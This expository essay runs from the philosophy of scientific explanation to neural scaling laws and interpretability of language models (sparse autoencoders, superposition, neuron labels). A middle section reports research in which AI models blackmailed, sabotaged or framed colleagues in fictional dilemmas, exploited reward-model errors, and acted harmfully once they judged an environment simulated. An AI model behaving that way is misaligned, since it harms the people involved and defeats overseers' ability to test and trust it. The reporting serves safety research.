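The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked in 1975 why a square peg passes through a square hole in a board but not through a round one. Suppose the peg is 2 centimetres across and both holes are 2.1 centimetres across. The peg's diagonal is 2 × √2, or about 2.8 centimetres, so it can't enter the round hole if the peg and board are rigid. In principle, a physicist could deduce the same result from the position of every atom in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this would be a far worse explanation, or none at all, because it hides the shape among facts that make no difference.

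The objection counts against Hempel and Oppenheim, since a deduction from the atoms could meet all four of their conditions. It is also a problem for the view that mechanisms explain better the more completely we describe them. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that accounts of mechanisms need further restrictions on what counts as a good explanation. Craver and David Kaplan have replied that they never asked for every detail, only for the relevant ones.

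Interventions provide a way to choose which facts belong in an explanation. Replacing a square pine peg with a steel one would not get it through a round hole, so the material is irrelevant. Planing off the corners would, so the shape matters. As van Fraassen said, the choice depends on the question. If someone wants to know why the peg stuck in a square hole after a wet winter, the material matters. But once the question is clear, which changes would have made a difference does not depend on the person asking.

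### Bridges and proofs

The explanation of the peg relies more on geometry than on physics, and some explanations seem to be almost entirely mathematical. In the eighteenth century the people of Königsberg wondered why nobody could find a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler showed in 1736 that there was none. The river divided the city into four areas. A walker who passes through an area uses two bridges, one to enter and one to leave, so every area except those where the walk starts and ends must have an even number of bridges. In Königsberg all four areas had an odd number, with five bridges in one and three in each of the others.

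Marc Lange, a philosopher of science, argued in 2013 that explanations like this work by mathematical necessity, not by giving causes. The walkers would have failed even if the laws of physics had been different, as long as the bridges stayed where they were and the walkers had to use them.

But this explanation also shows how the outcome would have differed. If the city had built an eighth bridge between any two of the areas, those two would each have had an even number of bridges, leaving only two areas with an odd number. A walker could then have started in one of the odd areas and finished in the other. People can build or remove bridges, so someone who follows Woodward can say that the arrangement of the bridges made a difference to whether the walk was possible, even though the arrangement is connected to that outcome by a mathematical proof.

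Craver and Mark Povich found a further difficulty for Lange in 2017. Like the flagpole calculation, such proofs can be reversed. If we watch someone cross every bridge in a city exactly once, we can deduce that no more than two areas have an odd number of bridges, but the walk does not explain why the bridges are where they are. To rule out that reversed explanation, Lange needs something besides the mathematics. The obvious candidate is that moving a bridge can change which walks are possible, while taking a walk doesn't move any bridges.

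## Regularities in how networks train and behave

Scaling laws for neural networks are about as compact as Kepler's laws. They describe how a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as engineers enlarge the model or train it on more text, but they don't explain what produces the curve.

The error is a language model's average loss on text that researchers kept out of its training. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1/4 gives 1.39.

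In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted the losses of many language models with

L = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly weights) and N_c is a constant. Since 2^−0.076 is 0.949, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5 per cent, whether the model grows from one million to two or from one billion to two. Halving the loss this way would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) gives their exponents for the amount of text, 0.095, and for computation, 0.050. Doubling the text therefore cuts the loss by about 6 per cent and doubling the computation by about 3, provided nothing else holds the model back.

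These gains are small, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the influence of scaling laws to their range instead. The laws hold over many orders of magnitude, so engineers can train a few cheap models and forecast the loss of an expensive one. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports such a forecast for an unusual kind of network, whose units send pulses as nerve cells do. A curve fitted at four computing budgets predicted a loss of 2.74 at ten times the largest budget, and the model the researchers then trained reached 2.76.

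### Spending a fixed budget

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. The same amount of computation can therefore train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Kaplan's team concluded that the best number of parameters grows as the amount of computation to the power 0.73. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the power at 0.50. With ten times the computation, the best model under Kaplan's law has 5.4 times the parameters and trains on 1.9 times the text, while under Hoffmann's both grow by a factor of 3.2. With a thousand times the computation, the increase in parameters under Kaplan's law is about five times the increase under Hoffmann's.

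Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. Hoffmann's team tested their own by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had used about the same computation on a quarter of the text. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the formula that Hoffmann's team fitted:

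L = 406.4 / N^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849 + 1.693.

The last number represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model could remove. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 0.085 + 0.142 + 1.693 = 1.920. With four times the parameters and a quarter of the tokens, it gives 0.053 + 0.211 + 1.693 = 1.957, because cutting the text raises the loss more than adding parameters lowers it. The formula summarises more than 400 training runs with five fitted numbers, the sort of economy Mach wanted from a law.

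Engineers no longer follow either law as a recipe. Hoffmann's result became a rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, but engineers often exceed it on purpose because a smaller model takes less computation each time someone uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's formula would give it a loss of 1.94, close to Chinchilla's, with a ninth of the parameters and about a quarter more training computation. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that such long training is also worthwhile when users draw many answers from a model for each question. Fresh text is also becoming scarce, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a law that counts reused text as a smaller amount of fresh text.

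The figure of 1.94 may be unreliable. The runs used to fit Hoffmann's formula had at most 341 tokens per parameter, and the formula itself doesn't include that limit.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Pearce and Song traced much of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team had left out the embeddings, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. In Hoffmann's models, a network with N other parameters has roughly

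N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

in total. When N is a billion, the table adds less than 5 per cent. When N is ten million, it doubles the count. Kepler could neglect the planets' masses, but many of Kaplan's models were small enough for the table to matter.

To check this, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan's team had studied, and counted parameters the way that team had. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published version of Hoffmann's constants they used. They also trained five very small models and analysed the same runs twice. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

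Porian and colleagues rebuilt Kaplan's set-up and changed it piece by piece, in more than 900 training runs. Kaplan's team first found an exponent of 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for one of their training settings, so the rebuilt version starts near the higher figure. These are the results on one of the two bodies of text. R² measures how closely the fitted line follows the points, and a perfect fit has an R² of 1.

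| Set-up | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| Count the cost of the last layer | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.993 |
| Add learning-rate decay | 0.57 | 0.998 |
| Tune other settings to each model's size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.997 |

Ignoring the last layer, which scores the possible next tokens, understates the compute used in training by roughly 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. Training begins with a warm-up, during which the steps grow to full size. Kaplan's team used the same long warm-up for every model, so small models needed extra text to get through it. That made the best amount of text seem to grow slowly with the compute budget and the best model size seem to grow fast.

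The difference in counting accounts for nearly the whole gap in Pearce and Song's study, but well under half of it in the study by Porian's team. One likely reason is that the models Pearce and Song trained had at most 4.6 million parameters, so the parts that handle vocabulary made up a much larger share of each model.

The R² column shows that Kaplan's set-up produced a nearly perfect straight line, but its slope was wrong for anyone planning a large model. The law accurately described those runs. Part of the slope came from the warm-up, which researchers discovered by changing the warm-up and could not have learned from the fit.

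But a fit can be useful before anyone knows its causes. Hoffmann's team corrected the law through more careful description two years before these explanations appeared, even though their own explanation of the disagreement was mostly wrong. They attributed it to learning-rate decay, the shrinking of the training steps towards the end of a run. Adding decay moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final set-up reached 0.50 without it.

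### When two factors move together

Good experimental design can prevent some of these errors before anyone has a theory. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, studied what happens when researchers fit a formula like Hoffmann's to runs that all have the same ratio of text to parameters. Suppose the ratio is 20 and both exponents are 0.3. The part of the loss that training can reduce is then

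A / N^0.3 + B / (20N)^0.3 = (A + 0.407B) / N^0.3.

The runs determine only the sum in the brackets. That sum is 563 if A and B are both 400, and also if A is 200 and B is 891, so runs at 20 tokens per parameter cannot distinguish these two laws. Going from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter would lower the reducible loss by 14 per cent under the first law and by 32 per cent under the second.

This is confounding, as in the example of smokers who also exercise, and the remedy is to vary the two factors separately. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models and found that designs that varied the factors separately predicted new models better in 97 per cent of comparisons. Of the 24 published designs they also examined, 13 had too little variety by their criterion, though Hoffmann's had enough.

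Even with varied data, the choice of formula matters. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a modified one on the same runs, with R² values of 0.995 and 0.998 respectively. When extrapolated to larger models, Hoffmann's formula had errors about three times as big as the modified one's, though at the most distant points the two did about equally badly.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues want to derive such laws instead of fitting them. They call their programme learning mechanics and argue from five lines of evidence that a mathematical theory of training is already emerging.

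Mathematicians can calculate exactly how the weights change during training in some simplified networks, such as those whose units only output weighted sums of their inputs. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and real networks often learn simple patterns first too. In theoretical networks of infinite width, training either leaves the internal activations almost unchanged or reshapes them, depending on how the output is scaled. Ordinary networks show both kinds of behaviour.

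The third line of evidence consists of empirical laws, such as scaling laws. The fourth concerns the settings engineers choose, such as the size of the training steps. The best step size usually shrinks as a network gets wider, but theorists have found a way to scale the network that keeps the best step size nearly constant, so engineers can tune a small network and copy the setting to a large one. Finally, networks of different designs often end up alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

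One of the empirical laws shows how a regularity can acquire a partial explanation. Suppose that along one direction in the space of weights the loss is ½λθ², where θ is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so a training step of size η changes θ to

θ(new) = (1 − ηλ) θ(old).

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a curvature λ of 19, each step multiplies θ by −0.9, so θ shrinks. With λ at 21, each step multiplies θ by −1.1, so it grows. The boundary between shrinking and growing is at λ = 2/η, which here is 20. When researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the largest curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there, and the plateau moves when they change η. Theorists can explain why the climb stops. In a real network, the growing swings push the weights towards regions of lower curvature. The cause of the climb is clear only for simplified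 networks.

Simon and colleagues expect theorists to eventually derive scaling laws from deeper principles, as happened with Kepler's laws and the sine law of refraction. The comparison with Kepler makes scaling laws look slightly more universal than they are. The exponent in Kepler's third law is 3/2 for every planet and moon, whereas scaling exponents are not simple fractions and change with the data, and perhaps with the architecture and training method. Hooke's law, which is also on their list, seems closer, since each spring has its own stiffness that has to be measured.

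They also say the theory should start from the equations of training, and that any assumption it makes about weights or performance should eventually be derived from those equations. It should make numerical predictions that simple experiments can check, and make clear where it stops applying. A law derived this way could predict how the exponent would change if the training text were different, which a fitted law cannot do.

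Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Learning mechanics deals with aggregate quantities such as the loss, and leaves interpretability researchers to look for parts of a network whose roles people can describe in words. Simon and colleagues doubt that mathematics alone will account for meaning, because nobody can write down a formula for telling cats from dogs by their pixels. They hope that theory can show when interpretability's assumptions hold, such as the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and why training produces the mechanisms that researchers find. Interpretability researchers would in turn find phenomena for theorists to explain.

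### Deriving an exponent from text

When Simon and colleagues wrote, no theory could reliably predict scaling exponents in realistic settings. They cited one attempt, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), as progress. It covers how loss falls as the amount of text grows.

The derivation needs two measurements. The first is how much the preceding words help in predicting the next one. After n tokens of context, the uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks as n^−γ. The second is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n positions apart, it falls as n^−β.

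A network has to learn these connections from a finite sample of P tokens, where random noise has a size of about P^−½. It can detect a connection at distance n only if n^−β is larger than the noise, so the longest usable distance is

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

If the network makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining reducible loss is proportional to (n*)^−γ. Substituting for n* gives

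L − L∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)),

where L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited text. More text helps, on this account, because it lets the network look further back.

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88. The predicted exponent is 0.325 / (2 × 0.88), or 0.185, so ten times the text should cut the reducible loss by about 35 per cent. For a set of Wikipedia articles they predicted 0.141. They then trained networks on different amounts of each dataset and fitted the resulting losses.

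| | Predicted range | Measured range |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, first 5 points | 0.172–0.198 | 0.177–0.195 |
| TinyStories, first 12 points | 0.172–0.198 | 0.149–0.175 |
| Wikipedia, all 8 points | 0.116–0.166 | 0.147–0.161 |

The agreement is good for a formula with no constant adjusted to match the loss curves, but it is weaker over the full range of TinyStories, where the two ranges barely overlap. The theory should fail once the usable distance approaches the longest passage a network can process, which may account for the drift. The team also had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks, because counting every possible passage is impractical. Several quite different kinds of model gave similar values, however. The usable distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models process passages of 100,000 or more.

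Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers to predict random walks on networks of points. The loss followed scaling laws even when the correlations in the data did not follow a power law. The same kind of curve can therefore have more than one cause, as Poincaré would have expected. This makes a power law in the loss poor evidence for any particular explanation of it, though it doesn't refute the derivation for ordinary language.

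Changing the text is a better test. Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks on text from simpler and simpler language models, and the exponents shifted steadily. But simplifying text changes many of its properties at once. A sharper experiment would change β while holding γ fixed and check whether the exponent moved by the predicted amount. Researchers can do this with artificial languages, and Cagnetta's team cites earlier work of that kind.

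### Patterns of behaviour

A model's loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, so even a very harmful kind of answer hardly affects it if that kind is very rare. People who want to predict how a model will act so have to look for regularities in its behaviour.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22 per cent of trials on average. The researchers wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on answers that avoided such actions, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. Training on answers that also discussed the ethics of the situation reduced it to 3 per cent, and using about three times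 as much of this material reduced it to about 1 per cent.

Training on cases like the original test nearly eliminated the problem on that test, but it did not improve results on Anthropic's separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misconduct. The training made the model's behavior in the test's dilemmas a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere, much as moving a barometer's needle by hand makes it a poor guide to the weather. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training could make misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

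Training worked better with a different set of examples, in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The model is never tempted in these conversations, so they look much less like the test. Three million tokens of them lowered the rate about as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas, and the model trained on the advice conversations also did best on the audit's overall measure of misconduct.

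The researchers think this worked because the examples taught reasons as well as correct choices. Some evidence supports this. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's statement of the model's values, and when the researchers skipped this step, misconduct rose to 19 per cent. But a rewrite can change an answer's tone, detail and clarity as well as its reasons. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully explain several of their findings, which limits their ability to predict what the same methods will do in new settings.

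### Trusting a pattern on new inputs

Statistics can put a probable limit on a model's rate of misconduct when new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 randomly chosen trials, its true rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, since a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 only about one time in twenty. A rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean 3,000 incidents in a million uses. The calculation also doesn't apply to kinds of request that the trials left out. Anthropic reports a rate of zero on these dilemmas for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, but Kutasov's team does not treat that as a guarantee for other situations.

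Knowing why the pattern held helps in judging whether it will hold for new kinds of input. Pearce and Song's explanation implies that leaving out the embeddings matters less as models grow, so an engineer can work out when to account for them. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes scaling laws as remarkably consistent, but warns that the laws' assumptions break down in physics searches for rare signals, where data are limited.

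Researchers who cannot explain a pattern can still test rival accounts of it by choosing new inputs on which the accounts predict different behaviour. In a study of hidden objectives, Anthropic trained a model to exploit 47 known errors in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The model might have learned 47 separate habits or a general tendency to seek high scores. Both accounts fit its behaviour on those 47 errors, so the researchers had held out five others. A model with only the 47 habits would not be expected to exploit these.

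Researchers can vary the topic, the available tools or the names in a test, and small changes sometimes affect behaviour. In one of the fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Varying whether the situation is a test is much harder. After some cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic tried to reproduce the behaviour in simulated environments. The models took harmful actions there only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because the models were right, Anthropic was cautious about what the results implied for real environments.

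## Lists of features and neurons inside a network

When a model can recognise a test, its behaviour during the test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, so researchers have a reason to look inside it. But looking inside may only describe the network. A researcher may compile an accurate list of which parts respond to which inputs and still not know what caused any of the network's answers.

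The obvious parts of a network to list are its neurons, the units in its ordinary layers. Researchers run many texts or images through the network, pick out the ones that activate a neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. In the late 2010s, a group at OpenAI began doing this with InceptionV1, an image classifier Google built in 2014. Many of its neurons had one clear theme, such as edges that curve at a particular angle, but others, which researchers call polysemantic, seemed to have several. The best known of these responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

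### Six concepts in four neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons. There are six ways to choose two of them, so six concepts can each have a pair. Cat faces activate neurons 1 and 2, car fronts 1 and 3, bridges 2 and 4, pianos 3 and 4, and two more concepts take the remaining pairs. Neuron 1 belongs to three of these pairs, so a researcher who studies it alone will see it respond to three unrelated things. A neuron in the next layer can still detect cats by computing

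max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of neurons 1 and 2. A cat face gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A car front activates only the first of the two neurons, and the result is 0.

The scheme fails when certain concepts appear in the same input. A car on a bridge activates all four neurons, and the cat detector gives 1 although there is no cat. A network can tolerate such errors if most concepts are absent from most inputs, as they are in ordinary text and pictures. If networks work this way, which concepts share a neuron is nearly arbitrary, and people who study neurons one at a time will learn little.

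### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover the concepts from the activations, without telling it what the concepts are. It takes in the activations x of one layer for one word or image. In the example, a cat face gives x = (1, 1, 0, 0). The first half of the autoencoder turns x into a code f, which has one number for each entry in a dictionary:

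f = max(0, Wx + b).

Here W and b are weights that the autoencoder learns, and the dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. The second half rebuilds the activations by adding up dictionary entries in the amounts given by the code:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each entry d is a list as long as x, and so a direction in the space of activations. (Most versions also add a constant.) Training adjusts both halves to reduce

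loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using entries, weighted by λ, which makes most of the code numbers zero for any given input. The entries must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the entries long and the code numbers tiny.

In the example, the right dictionary has six entries, and the one for cats is (1, 1, 0, 0). With λ at 0.4 and a code of 1 for cats, the reconstruction is exact and the loss is 0.4. A code of 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.38, with 0.02 from reconstruction error and 0.36 from the penalty, so the autoencoder learns a code for cats that is too small. Some later designs avoid this by allowing a fixed number of active entries instead of penalizing them.

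The penalty can also produce the wrong entries. Suppose that cats only ever appear with pianos in the training pictures, so that x is (1, 1, 1, 1). Using the separate entries for cats and pianos gives a penalty of 2λ. A merged entry of the same length as either one has 0.71 in each place. It rebuilds x at a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training will therefore favour a "cat with piano" entry, even if later layers process cats and pianos separately.

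Each entry starts with only a number. To label it, a program collects the passages in which it is most active, and a language model reads them and writes a short description. A second model can test the description by using it to predict how strongly the entry will respond to the words in new passages. The descriptions vary in quality. On Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such entries, a language model described one entry for Llama 3.3 70B as "clean and prepared processing", and it is hard to think of a passage that would prove this label wrong.

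Researchers call the entries "features", the same word they use for properties that the network represents. They cannot tell from the loss formula whether an entry corresponds to such a property.

### The inventories of 2023 and 2024

The method first attracted wide attention with *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. A rater scored neurons and features from 0 to 14 for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. In 2024 an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and others to lies and deception. Anthropic's researchers warned against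 reading much into the deception features, since a model would need some such representation just to follow a detective story, whether or not it was telling lies itself.

Some people hoped that a complete list of features would let engineers check everything a model represents for signs of danger. That plan works only if the list leaves little out and its entries are the units the network itself uses.

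Later results weakened both assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, recount a 2025 study in which Patrick Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one, which is to be expected of a larger dictionary. The more damaging finding was that many of its features were combinations of features from the smaller one. An "Einstein" feature, for example, broke down into scientist, Germany and famous person. Lin and Liu conclude that individual features cannot be credited with causing behaviour if the decomposition is arbitrary. The result does undermine the idea that features are indivisible units with one correct list, though "arbitrary" is too strong for dictionaries that share two thirds of their entries. In another 2025 study, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two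 large dictionaries for the same layer shared just 30 per cent of their features when only the random starting weights differed.

The reconstructions also lost information that mattered. Researchers can replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version and measure how much worse the model predicts the next word. Suppose, with invented figures, that the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.2, and that replacing the layer with zeros would raise it to 10. A common score counts this as recovering 97.5 per cent of the loss, which looks excellent. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed measuring instead how much computation it would take to train an equally bad model. With the best autoencoders of the time, the answer was usually less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the original amount. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the general point but said that the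 right scaling curve is hard to find. In the invented example, the rise from 2.0 to 2.2 corresponds to about 7 times less computation on Kaplan's curve and about 25 times less on Hoffmann's.

In 2025 Nanda's team reported that classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features were worse at recognising harmful requests than ordinary probes, which are small classifiers trained directly on activations. The gap was clearest on kinds of request that had not appeared in training. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Others kept using them as a kind of clustering, which is good for a first look at unfamiliar data but likely to miss some things and group others oddly.

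Sparse autoencoders can produce plausible features from a network whose weights are still random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a similar problem in neuroscience. In a 2009 experiment, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it did not correct for the huge number of spots tested. One likely reason random networks yield plausible features is that text has a structure of its own, some of which passes through the network. A list of sensible-looking features is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned in training, unless it is clearly better than the list for an untrained network.

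### Goodfire returns to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on InceptionV1 at OpenAI before moving to the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the detour had been unnecessary. He holds that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, including evidence he had helped collect. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car detector in InceptionV1 that seemed to feed into several unrelated dog neurons. They took this to be superposition, with the car stored in a combination of neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

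His best evidence comes from retraining. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable. He added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, and found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, rather than mixing more unrelated concepts as we would expect if a shortage of neurons forced such concepts together. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

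This shows that crowding need not produce polysemantic neurons, but it is less clear what produced them in the original network. Cammarata blames faults that affected its later layers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to the early layers, and reports that they split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features and revealed curve detectors that were missing from the neurons. An explanation limited to the later layers does not cover these findings.

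Cammarata's figures for language models are rougher. An OpenAI project that he started found in 2023 that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, which can take either sign in modern designs.) He thinks much of the apparent mixing of jobs comes from a neuron's original job expanding. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Other cases came from faults in the tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because it was often predicting the word "boat", which a tool that examined only the preceding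 words had missed.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one calls a single job. That is a serious weakness, because an imaginative person can find a link between almost any two things. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, reports his new explanation that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. This may well be right, and people can test it by checking whether the neuron responds to a V cut from plain card and stops responding to a cat whose ears are hidden. The summary also reports the views of three sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand under 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings, though it is unclear how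 anyone would measure that. Nanda found the work interesting but thought it changed the overall picture very little.

A transformer's layers communicate through the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each word that every layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects superposition in this stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries described the residual stream, so they would not be redundant even if the neurons were legible.

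### How well the labels predict

Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues examined a Qwen mixture-of-experts model. In this type of model, a router sends each word to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. The researchers zeroed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations for each word, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then sorted each neuron's activity into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, responded to Colorado and very occasionally to tornadoes.

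They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them in three ways. Given only a description, a model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

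These tests are stricter than asking whether a label sounds sensible, but random text is an easy comparison. Few random passages are about the western United States, so "Colorado" and "the Rocky Mountains" would do about equally well as labels. The figure of 95 per cent is also easy to misread when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time in each direction, only about one in fifty of the passages the judge picks out will activate the neuron.

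Before Goodfire returned to neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. A sparse description can still include a great many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token so that the loss rises by no more than Goodfire's 2.9 per cent. The table shows the smallest and largest models in each of four families.

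| Family | Model size (parameters) | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

As the Gemma 3 models grow, the share of neurons kept falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number kept rises twentyfold. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a clear label, nobody could read all the labels for a single word. Goodfire's figure leaves out an expert that is active for every word. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8 to about 18 per cent.

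### Which text the labels come from

A neuron's label depends on the text used to test it. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron could seem to stand for one concept in one collection of text and for a different concept in another. Mixture-of-experts models may have a similar problem by design, because the neurons in an expert receive only the words the router sends them. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the words with a simple clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their selectivity came from the sorting. No one has yet checked this in the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the word itself.

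testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people wanted to interpret models partly in order to anticipate strange and harmful behaviour, which ordinary text seldom provokes. The post suggests trying the methods on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and on puzzles whose pattern the model must work out from the prompt. It also proposes a good minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict more about the model's behaviour than someone could guess by reading the prompt.

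Labels based on inputs can also miss what a neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely, whether the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs mix hacking with scripture, and its automatic description does not mention John, although its effect on the output is simple. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. That supports Cammarata, though it also means that many existing labels describe a neuron's inputs when they should describe its output.

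### From a classification to an explanation

In the eighteenth century, Carl Linnaeus classified flowering plants largely by counting their stamens. His system was easy to use, though he knew it grouped some unrelated plants together. Lists of neurons can be similarly useful, whether or not their labels match the network's own divisions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen by their labels generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An engineer without such examples may find these neurons helpful.

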